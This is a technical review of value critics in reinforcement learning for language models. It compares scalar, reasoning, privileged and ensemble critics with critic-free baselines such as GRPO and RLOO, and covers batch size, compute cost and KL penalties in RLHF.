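Shan and colleagues argue that adding parameters can't remove one limit on scalar critics. A transformer computes each value prediction in a fixed number of layers. Earlier work showed that transformers with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, those solvable by shallow circuits. The class P, which includes TC⁰, contains every problem a computer can solve in a polynomial number of sequential steps. Most theorists believe that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰.

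Other work constructed decision problems in which computing the optimal value is as hard as any problem in P. If P is larger than the class TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can compute those values in one pass. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, because each new token adds another pass through the network.

The argument makes the flat scaling result plausible but doesn't establish its cause. It concerns exact answers to specially constructed problems and the value of the best possible policy. A critic only has to approximate the value of one policy on ordinary mathematics problems. The argument also requires the reasoning to get longer as the problem grows. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning length is limited in practice, and in their experiments the limit was 1,024 tokens.

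Other evidence shows that scalar critics haven't reached such a limit and that training difficulties account for at least part of their error. Shan and colleagues found large differences in error between random seeds, whereas well-trained critics should all end up near the same error if expressive power were the only obstacle. Li and colleagues reduced the error of a scalar critic without changing its architecture.

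### A critic that reasons before it predicts

The reasoning critic, GenAC, keeps the language model's normal output layer. It receives the problem, the partial solution, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. It writes a short analysis and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10.

The critic first imitates analyses written by GPT-5 and then trains by reinforcement learning. If its prediction is $\hat v$ and the response earns $r$, the critic's own reward is $1-(r-\hat v)^2$. When the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average of this reward is

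$$1 - p(1-p) - (p-\hat v)^2,$$

which is highest at $\hat v = p$. The critic thus earns most by giving the true success rate, even though it trains on single outcomes.

GPT-5 was a poor critic. Its mean squared error was 0.129, about twice that of a trained scalar critic, presumably because a critic must know how often this particular policy recovers from a mistake as well as how to judge a solution. Training the 8-billion-parameter critic to imitate GPT-5 brought its error to 0.137, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.051. Without the information about the policy, the final error was 0.058. Without the imitation stage, it was 0.056, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from training on outcomes.

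The advantage over a scalar critic was larger on unfamiliar problems. These are the mean squared errors of critics trained only on problems from the first row's dataset:

| Problems | Scalar critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Math 500 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 |

Unlike the scalar critics, the reasoning critics also improved steadily with size and varied little between seeds.

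The benefit for the policy is less certain. After 200 training steps, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests. Three runs of VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained scalar critic, scored 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%, and three runs of GRPO averaged 50.0%. Shan and colleagues describe GenAC as clearly distinguished from both, but they trained it only once, and its 0.7-point lead over the best VC-PPO run is smaller than the 0.8-point range among the VC-PPO runs.

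Their set-up may also understate the benefit, because they trained the policy with λ = 1, and the more accurate critic of Manvi and colleagues helped only at λ = 0.

GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, or 3.8 times as much as GRPO, because it writes around 300 tokens of analysis for every 120 tokens of response. Shan and colleagues calculate that making ten predictions for a 4,000-token response instead of 33 would reduce the computation to about 1.3 times that of PPO, but they did not train a policy at that setting.

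### Keeping predictions within the reward range

A much cheaper change is to rule out impossible predictions, as Qi and colleagues did to steady their λ = 0.99 run. An ordinary value head can output any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1. They replaced the head's raw output $z$ with

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right),$$

which always lies between the lowest and the highest possible reward.

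The bound also helped on Qi and colleagues' larger problem set. When they removed it from a run that worked well, the training reward rose more slowly and the AIME 2025 score fell. A complete version of their recipe, BPCO, had a higher explained variance throughout training than a baseline that lacked only the bound and the raw advantages. Both explained variances were measured against observed rewards, so this comparison avoids the problem described above.

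Venkatraman and colleagues achieve the same goal with a critic that outputs a probability of success, trained with a classification loss instead of squared error. They saw a small improvement in early experiments but did not test the change systematically. Both methods require a known reward range, which an automatic check provides.

Even with a bounded critic and Monte Carlo targets, the policy's λ mattered in the small BPCO test. With a fixed λ of 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME score peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, the score did not decline this way, but learning was slower. The best compromise was a length-dependent λ with α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token.

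### Giving the critic hidden information

The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. For example, a critic that sees the completed Sudoku grid can easily judge a partial solution, which is otherwise hard to do without solving the puzzle. Venkatraman and colleagues call a critic with such access a privileged value function.

Extra information $z$ adds no bias as long as it is independent of the next token, given the text so far. The average over the next token then splits into two factors:

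$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t,z)\,\big|\,s_t\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big] = 0.$$

The second factor is zero for the same reason that an ordinary baseline adds no bias. A reference answer meets the condition because it exists before the policy generates anything. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, but the response's own later tokens and reward do not. A critic that received the reward could predict it perfectly, and at λ = 1 every advantage would then be zero, so the policy would learn nothing.

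The guarantee covers only the baseline, so for an imperfect critic it holds only at λ = 1.

A reference answer helps a real critic because comparing a partial solution with a known answer is easier than working out the answer. A perfect critic would gain nothing from it, since the prompt already determines the answer. Other responses to the same problem help in a similar way, by showing the critic how often the policy succeeds and where it goes wrong.

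Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea with a 4-billion-parameter policy. They gave the critic the solution on Sudoku and Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's input or output, they gave the critic three other responses and their rewards. They averaged two runs on Reasoning Gym and three each on Sudoku and CodeIO.

The privileged critic gave the highest final reward in all four comparisons. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where explained variance also rose most, and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt, where explained variance rose least. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than a group average. Because these runs used λ = 1, the entire benefit came from less noisy advantages.

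On Reasoning Gym, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888, which corresponds to an averaging window of about 8,900 tokens, clearly raised the reward with both kinds of critic. Searches that compare only 0.95 and 1 would miss this improvement.

Qi and colleagues found a drawback to giving the critic the reference answers. On their 1,460 training problems, a critic with the answers had a higher explained variance, and the policy's training reward rose faster. The AIME 2025 score also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined. A better critic speeds up learning from the training problems, and with so few of them the policy soon overfits.

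With about 40,300 problems, the reference answers sped up training and improved the AIME score. Official solutions, available for only 7,300 of the problems, helped modestly. On open-ended prompts graded against a rubric, showing the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy. Qi and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to benefit. Greater accuracy may therefore help only where noisy advantages were limiting the policy.

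### Several small critics

A critic as large as the policy takes a lot of memory and compute, so Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested smaller ones in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. A single critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less than a full-sized critic did.

Averaging the predictions of two small critics hardly helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same responses, so they made nearly the same errors. Averaging lowers the error variance by only 2.5% when two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 25% when the correlation is 0.5.

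Liu and colleagues made the critics differ by splitting the responses to each prompt equally between them, so both critics train on every problem but see different attempts. Assigning whole problems to one critic or the other risked leaving each unreliable on some problems. With the responses split this way, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could train a 14-billion-parameter policy, while a single critic of that size could not. Two 4-billion-parameter critics gave the best results, about 3 points above GRPO on average. Using more than two critics brought no comparable gain. The method used about 20% less peak memory than a full-sized critic and saved around 20 seconds per step.

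It is unclear how much of this comes from more accurate values. The full method, AsyPPO, also excludes from the policy update the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, on the reasoning that the policy has little left to learn from them. In one test that reused each batch four times, this step alone added about 6 points. Liu and colleagues mainly report policy scores and disagreement between critics, rather than the critics' errors measured against sampled continuations.

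Liu and colleagues also found that larger critics steadily raised the policy's best score. This may not contradict the result from Shan and colleagues, who measured prediction error on a frozen policy, with ten seeds per size. Liu and colleagues measured the score of a policy that kept changing, and they leave tests with more seeds to future work. A larger critic might follow a changing policy better without predicting a fixed one more accurately, but neither experiment tests this.

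### Checking accuracy before relying on the critic

A critic may be accurate on some problems and useless on others, so Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, check its accuracy on each problem. Instead of using a value head, their method, AC2, prompts the policy's own network with the problem and the partial response, and the network outputs a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. If the policy has solved the problem before, the prompt also includes that solution, which lowers the critic's error.

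For each problem, the program first runs a group of continuations to the end and compares their average reward with the critic's prediction. It starts using the critic once the recent error over all problems is low, the latest error on this problem is even lower, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. It then generates only the next 10,000 tokens of a response that may run to 50,000. The critic's prediction at the end of those tokens replaces the final reward, as in bootstrapping with λ = 0, but over long chunks instead of single tokens.

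On problems that have passed the check, the critic is trained to match the average of its own later predictions, so training could reinforce its errors. To guard against this, the program still runs a quarter of these problems to the end and records the real outcomes.

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.5% with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and later reached 20.6%. Without the check on each problem, progress stopped early because the policy also learned from predictions on problems the critic had not yet mastered. Progress also plateaued earlier with chunks of 2,000 tokens than with chunks of 10,000.

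## When is a learned value head worse than none?

All of these repairs keep the critic and either make it more accurate or limit when training relies on it. Critic-free methods are simpler. They use the average reward of a group of responses as the baseline, so they have no second network to train. A critic is worth training only if it gives a better baseline than that average, or if its estimates within a response add information that an average over whole responses can't.

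### The group average as a baseline

The two best-known critic-free methods are GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, and RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. If the $K$ responses to a prompt earn rewards $R_1$ to $R_K$, their advantages are

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = R_i - \frac1K\sum_{j} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward, while RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses. If one of four responses succeeds with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successful response has an advantage of 0.75 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. Each failure has an advantage of −0.25 under GRPO and −1/3 under RLOO. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which these figures leave out.

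GRPO's baseline includes the reward of the response being evaluated, which breaks the rule for an unbiased baseline. The harm is slight because, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, the GRPO advantage without the division is $(K-1)/K$ times the RLOO advantage. The average gradient therefore keeps its direction and shrinks by a quarter in this example.

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of success until a mistake at token 300 lowers the chance to 10%, and the response then fails. With an exact critic and λ = 1, every token up to and including the mistake gets −0.8, and every later token gets −0.1. With a group average of 0.8, RLOO gives every token −0.8, so it discourages sensible attempts to recover as strongly as the mistake. With λ = 0, an exact critic would put −0.7 on the mistake alone.

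A group average also has sampling error. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the RLOO baseline is 0.19 with 8 responses and 0.13 with 16. A critic therefore has to predict the success rate of such a problem to within about 0.19 to be a more accurate baseline than a group of eight at the first token. Many critics can't do that early in training. The group average is correct on average from the first update, never lags behind the policy, and adds no bootstrap error.

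Larger groups have limited benefits. At a fixed batch size, doubling the group size halves the number of different prompts. Venkatraman and colleagues add that a better estimate of a prompt's difficulty may do little to improve the advantages after the first token, because the chance of success has changed by then. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

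### The point at which a critic adds noise

*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple condition for when a critic is worse than a constant baseline. The derivation assumes a single reward at the end and λ = 1, so the advantage is the return minus the baseline.

Write the return as the true value plus luck, $G = V^\pi(s) + n$, where $n$ is the effect of everything the policy happens to write afterwards. The critic predicts $V^\pi(s) + e$. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance of the true values across texts, $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the luck and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the critic's error. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the return removes the true value and leaves $n - e$. Subtracting the overall mean leaves the luck plus the variation in the true values. The variances of the two advantages are therefore

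$$\text{critic: } \sigma_n^2 + \sigma_e^2, \qquad \text{constant: } \sigma_n^2 + \sigma_v^2.$$

The luck is the same in both, so the critic adds noise whenever its error varies more than the true values do. Dividing the first variance by the second and subtracting the result from one gives the explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = \frac{\sigma_v^2 - \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the explained variance shows which baseline is less noisy. We can compute the explained variance during training from returns and predictions alone, even though we can't observe $\sigma_v^2$ or $\sigma_e^2$.

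In the earlier example, the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. At the first token, $\sigma_v^2$ is 0.16 and $\sigma_n^2$ is 0.09, so a constant baseline leaves an advantage variance of 0.25. A critic whose error has a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers that variance to 0.18, with an explained variance of 0.28. At a standard deviation of 0.4, the critic only matches the constant baseline, and at 0.5 it raises the variance to 0.34, with an explained variance of −0.36.

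The EVPO method subtracts the critic's predictions when the explained variance is positive and the average reward otherwise. The critic keeps training in either case, so EVPO can use its predictions later.

### Where the condition can mislead

The theorem is about the variance of the advantages, but training depends on the variance of the gradient. Each token's advantage multiplies the gradient of its log-probability, which is almost zero for a token the policy was nearly certain to write, so a critic's errors on such tokens hardly matter. Suppose 90% of tokens are predictable, with an average squared gradient length of 0.01, and the other 10% have a squared length of 1. A critic that is exact on the uncertain tokens but has an error variance of 0.3 on the predictable ones has an average error variance of 0.27, above the 0.16 in the example. Its explained variance is −0.44, so EVPO would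 discard it. Yet the noise it adds to the gradient, token by token, is about a sixth of what the constant baseline adds.

The derivation also assumes that the average reward is exact. With a group of eight and a success rate of one half, the leave-one-out average has an error variance of 0.036. All responses to one prompt have the same true value at the first token, so $\sigma_v^2$ within that prompt is zero at that token. By the theorem, the average is then always better than a critic, even one with an error variance of 0.02, which is lower than the average's.

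Explained variance also depends on which responses go into the calculation. The published algorithm computes it separately for each prompt, but Pan and colleagues describe their Sokoban measurements as covering all 128 responses in a batch. A critic that predicts only how hard each prompt is scores well over a whole batch, but within a prompt its explained variance at the first token is zero, and it adds nothing to GRPO's average. A positive value over a mixed batch therefore shows only that the critic beats a single constant for all prompts, which is a much weaker baseline than GRPO's.

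EVPO can keep using a critic whose predictions for one prompt are all far too low, because explained variance is unaffected by constant offsets. The offset still makes the gradient noisier.

### Tests of the condition in training

Pan and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on a 6 × 6 version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. For roughly the first 150 training steps, the explained variance stayed near or below zero, the policy's gradients were unusually large, and its success rate was low and unstable.

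That is a correlation, so they ran two experiments to test for a causal effect. In the first, they replaced the critic's predictions with the average reward for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole. In the second, they trained only the critic for 200 steps before updating the policy. Both changes made learning faster and steadier than ordinary PPO, which is consistent with the benefit of value pretraining on long reasoning tasks.

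They also took a critic that had finished training on FrozenLake and added random noise to each of its predictions for another 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, compared with typical values of about 0.5. Performance fell with each increase and collapsed completely at 10.

This shows that noise in the critic harms the policy, but gives little indication of how much noise it takes. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 already pushes the explained variance to −3 or lower. At a standard deviation of 10, where the collapse occurred, the explained variance is below −390. The noise was also independent at every token, whereas a real critic's errors persist more from token to token and could do more harm at the same size.

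Varying EVPO's threshold is a better test of the boundary. Pan and colleagues tried explained variances of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and performance was best at 0. With a higher threshold, training went well at first but collapsed later, when the policy needed the critic. With a lower one, the undertrained critic slowed early training.

Their main comparison covers four tasks and uses a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the smaller one for the rest. The table gives each method's best success rate in percent.

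| Task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9 | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 13.3 | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 2.5 | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 33.2 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

The critic helped a lot on the three tasks with several turns and made no clear difference in mathematics. EVPO did best on all four. But Pan and colleagues chose the learning rates by how much PPO improved on the untrained model and then reused them for GRPO, which may explain part of GRPO's weak results on the games. Each score comes from 16 attempts at each of 32 test problems, so random variation in the attempts alone gives it a standard error of up to 2.2 points. The 0.6-point difference between PPO and GRPO in mathematics is much smaller than that, and EVPO's 3.7-point lead over GRPO there could also be due to chance.

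### Mixing the two baselines

A switch wastes information. When the explained variance is exactly zero, the critic and the constant are equally good, but their errors may differ, and an average of the two can then beat both. If the critic's error is unrelated to the true value, the best weight on the critic is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

When both variances are 0.16, the weight is one half and the mixture has an error variance of 0.08. Pan and colleagues derive this mixture but reject it as impossible to compute, because both variances depend on the true values, which are unknown. Under the same assumption, however, the weight is the slope of a regression of the returns on the critic's predictions, both of which the program has.

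TETHER, the second method in Venkatraman and colleagues' work on privileged critics, fits a weight of this kind. Its baseline for each token is

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,b^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V(s_t),$$

where $b^{\text{LOO}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. After each batch, the program finds the ρ that would have predicted the observed returns with the least squared error. It then moves its running value of ρ 5% of the way towards that number and uses the result for the next batch. The delay keeps the baseline independent of the rewards it helps to judge. Training starts at ρ = 0, with the group average alone.

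The fit addresses two of the gaps in EVPO's condition. It penalises constant offsets, because it minimises squared error rather than variance, and it accounts for the sampling error of the group average. Suppose the average of a group of eight has an error variance of 0.036 and the critic has an independent error variance of 0.09. At the first token, EVPO's rule would never use a critic this poor, but the best mixture gives it a weight of 0.28 and cuts the error variance by 28%. TETHER still ignores the length of each token's gradient, as Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses one ρ for all positions, although a nearly complete Sudoku is much easier to judge than an empty one.

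The tests used 4-billion-parameter models on Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of mathematical statements to prove in the formal language Lean. The critic had no hidden information and trained for only 20 steps before the policy started training.

| Task | TETHER against the critic alone | TETHER against the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | better | better |
| MiniF2F | better | better |
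| CodeIO | better | about equal |
| Sudoku | better | worse |

ρ rose higher on Sudoku than on any other task, so the critic predicted returns comparatively well by the end of training. But training with that critic alone gave its weakest results there, relative to the group average. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's bad early predictions set the policy back and that the damage compounded. If they are right, a critic's accuracy late in a run is a poor guide to whether it helped.

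The runs with a critic also used two more machines than the group-average runs on every task. On Reasoning Gym, they used four machines with eight GPUs each, compared with two for the group average. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of responses but not the amount of compute. Nobody has yet published a direct comparison of TETHER and EVPO.

Bai and colleagues use the two baselines one after the other. Their method, Li²SAO, starts with eight responses per prompt and GRPO's advantages. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus the group average, so it has to learn which responses in the group will succeed and can't lower its loss just by recognising easy prompts. Training switches permanently to one response per prompt and the critic's advantages once the critic has, for ten steps in a row, ranked at least 65% of success–failure pairs correctly and explained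 at least 20% of the variance within groups. The switch can't happen before step 60, and it happens by step 150 even if the critic hasn't met these thresholds.

The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over three years of the competition.

| Task and step | GRPO | Critic from the start | Li²SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, step 100 | 35.1 | 25.2 | 42.5 |
| Text only, step 500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
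| With Python, step 100 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| With Python, step 500 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.6 |

The hybrid led throughout. Its 7.4-point lead over GRPO on text-only problems at step 100 is hard to attribute to the critic, which had influenced the policy updates for at most 40 steps by then. The method also treats tokens generated by older versions of the policy differently, which may explain some of the gain.

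### Batch size and task length

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, but gradient measurements by Wei and colleagues suggest that which method is better depends on the batch size. They also compared more than 1,200 complete training runs, 96 of which trained language models.

Both methods used the same policy objective and number of responses per update. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model used a command line for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests scored the result. PPO's λ depended on response length, with α = 0.1 for heavy bootstrapping and 0.5 or 1.5 for light bootstrapping. The table gives average test scores in percent.

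| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
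| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points with 4 responses per update and by 1.9 with 16, but had no lead with 1,024. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods were within 0.6 points at 2,048.

Part of PPO's lead over GRPO at the smallest batch sizes may come from covering more problems. PPO needs only one response per problem, so a batch of four responses covers four problems. GRPO split the same batch into two problems with two responses each, so each response had only one other to compare with.

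In these results, heavy bootstrapping makes a critic worse than none. With α = 0.1, PPO fell 2.0 points behind GRPO at 1,024 responses and was still 1.2 behind at 4,096, while the lightly bootstrapped versions kept level. In the control tasks, GRPO also eventually overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in five of six settings, but the lightly bootstrapped versions in only three. PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the critic there served almost entirely as a baseline.

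GRPO needed more episodes per update to catch up on longer tasks. In Pendulum with α = 0.1, it took the lead from 4 episodes per update when episodes had 5 actions, from 256 when they had 25, and from 65,536 when they had 200. A bound on the noise suggests why. Without a baseline, the gradient from one episode is the final reward times the sum of the log-probability gradients of all $H$ actions. These log-probability gradients each average zero given what came before, so they are uncorrelated and their average squared lengths add up. If each average squared length is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the episode's gradient is at most $CH$. The noise can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the task, while each episode still has only one reward. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover bootstrapped advantages or group averages, but the measured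 order of the tasks is consistent with it.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting. Their standard errors, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, come from testing the same trained model eight times, so they exclude variation between training runs. PPO leads by 2.9 to 5.9 points in four comparisons at the smaller batch sizes, but all four use the same two GRPO runs. The mathematics experiments had three runs per setting, and the standard error between runs reached 1.2 points at the smallest batch size.

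The critics in both settings were also better informed than an ordinary value head, because Wei and colleagues pretrained them and showed them the reference solution or the hidden tests. In mathematics, they compared the informed critic with one that did not see the solution. At the last token, the informed critic explained 97% of the variance in the returns and the other explained 53%, yet the average test scores of the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.3 points. Near the start of a response, the two critics were almost equally accurate, and the better prediction at the end evidently changed little. There is no such comparison for the terminal tasks.

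### Is the critic worth its computing cost?

A critic can save computation if it lets training use fewer responses. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO scored 32.9 with 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours. Pretraining the critic, which is done once, took about 50 more GPU-hours. This brings PPO's total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's.

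With 2,048 responses per update, the comparison reversed, and GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO reached the highest average in the table, 48.3, with 1,024 responses, and larger batches didn't improve on it. But every run in a setting had the same number of updates, so Wei and colleagues didn't test whether GRPO could reach PPO's score at a small batch size by training for longer, which would also take little computation.

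The more compute a response takes relative to an update, the more a critic can save. In the terminal tasks, generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, not counting the machines that ran the agent's commands.

### Two views of the critic

Wei and colleagues trace the shift away from critics to DeepSeek-R1's success with GRPO, after which most open projects dropped them to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable value estimates. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that critic-free methods dominate current practice and that nearly all methods assign credit from the observed return alone. The evidence above supports leaving out the critic for short tasks with large batches and responses that take little compute to generate. In these settings a group average is accurate enough, and a critic uses extra resources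 and adds another component to tune.

The case for bringing back the value head starts with tasks where groups of attempts are hard to use. An agent that repairs software may work for minutes or hours, and attempts vary greatly in length. If one attempt in ten is very slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow attempt, and GRPO can't compute any advantage for the group until it finishes. In asynchronous training, the policy changes during the wait, so the finished responses go out of date. In live use, there may be only one attempt at each request, so there is no group to average.

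Hou and colleagues designed SAO, their single-response method with a pretrained critic, for this situation. They compared it with GRPO using 128 responses per update for each method. SAO used one response to each of 128 prompts, and GRPO used eight responses to each of 16 prompts. Both methods drop tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy wrote them, and GRPO collapsed without this step. The model has 30 billion parameters. The first four tests are competition mathematics with access to Python, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix.

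| Test | Before RL | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 23.0 | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The two methods performed about equally for roughly the first 400 steps, and then SAO did better. This is consistent with the results of Wei and colleagues, who found that critics helped at 128 responses per update. Their results also suggest that SAO's lead might shrink with larger batches, which Hou and colleagues didn't test.

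Their ablations show that the critic is worth having only if it is trained carefully. When they updated it once per policy update instead of twice, the BeyondAIME score fell from 74.8 to 69.8, below GRPO's. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, because those layers produced most of its unusually large gradients. Training them lowered the AIME score from 97.3 to 90.6, again below GRPO's. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt takes much less compute, but it scored only 79.8 on AIME and 55.3 on BeyondAIME.

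Tasks with several turns need one further change. Text that the agent didn't write, such as a program's output, separates its actions, and a surprise in that text would otherwise affect the differences between the critic's values at successive tokens. SAO skips these tokens and computes the TD error from the last token of one action to the first token of the next. Hou and colleagues also tried using one value per turn, which SAPO does successfully on household tasks. After 400 steps, this scored 60.5 or 62.8 on BeyondAIME, depending on how they defined the turn's value, compared with 66.8 for values at every token.

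The critic also adapted quickly when the goal changed. In a simulation of live learning, another language model scored short pieces of writing, and the style it rewarded changed twice during training. SAO recovered faster after each change than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards from before the change.

*Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) uses SAO's advantages to train coding agents because each attempt is a resource-intensive session with many turns. It describes this choice as an engineering trade-off, not as evidence that the critic is better than GRPO in general. Hou and colleagues likewise warn that their conclusions may not transfer to smaller models, shorter responses or RLHF without agents.

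## Do these findings hold when the reward is learned from human preferences?

Most of the critic fixes described so far were developed on tasks with automatic checks, usually of mathematics answers. These checks give a reward of 0 or 1, so the critic's predictions have known limits. A reward model's scores have no fixed range. Clipping the scores would set one, but the KL penalties would still have no lower limit, so a value head confined to the reward range can't be used here without changes.

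A reward model also makes errors, and because it gives the same text the same score every time, sampling more responses doesn't average them away. Responses to preference prompts are often shorter, which makes the observed return less noisy and a critic less necessary. RLHF also usually applies a KL penalty to every token, which many runs with verifiable rewards leave out.

Few of the recent critic recipes have been tested with rewards learned from human preferences. BPCO tested a similar setting, in which responses were graded against a rubric. There, a critic given more information predicted the reward more accurately, but this did not improve the policy.

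### The critic must also predict the KL penalty

With a penalty on every token, the value of a half-written response has two parts:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = S^\pi(s_t) - \beta K^\pi(s_t).$$

Here $S^\pi$ is the expected score of the finished response, and $K^\pi$ is the expected sum of the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model from token $t$ to the end. The two models are identical at the start of training, so $K^\pi$ is zero. As the policy moves away from the reference model, $K^\pi$ grows, and the correct value falls even if the expected score stays the same.

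The correct value also changes when β does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes in its description of PPO that some programs adjust β during training. Suppose the expected divergence over a whole response is 6, the target in OpenAI's 2019 code, and the program raises β from 0.15 to 0.20. The correct value at the first token drops by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, although neither the policy nor the reward model has changed. Halfway through the response it drops by about 0.15, and at the end by almost nothing. The critic's predictions are too high by these amounts until it learns the new values.

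At λ = 1, this is a baseline error and cancels on average. At lower λ, the advantage weights the next few tokens' divergence by the new β and most of the later divergence by the old one. Suppose the text after token A has a total divergence of 4 and the text after token B has 2, each spread evenly over 200 tokens. The higher β should lower A's advantage by 0.1 more than B's. At λ = 0.95, the update misses about 90% of that difference.

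The effect is probably small if β changes slowly. A controller that changes β by 1% per batch shifts the first value in this example by only 0.009. A sudden change, or a long run in which the critic learns slowly, would do more harm. Reward normalisation with running statistics also moves the target, because it rescales $S^\pi$ as the spread of the scores changes.

A critic with separate outputs for $S^\pi$ and $K^\pi$ would avoid the problem, since the program could recombine them at any β. APA, the method in the 2023 paper, avoids it by keeping the KL penalty out of the advantage, so the critic has to predict only the score. But APA trains the policy's log-probability for each token towards the reference model's log-probability plus $\hat A_t/\beta$, so value errors enter the target directly. With β = 0.1, an advantage that is 0.3 too high raises the target log-probability by 3, which multiplies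 the target probability by about 20.

### PPO against simpler methods on dialogue and summaries

The best-known evidence on λ in RLHF predates the work on long reasoning. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It tested λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the training reward rose with every increase. The paper counts 0.95 among the settings with little bias, although at that setting the advantages of early tokens rely mostly on the critic, even in short responses.

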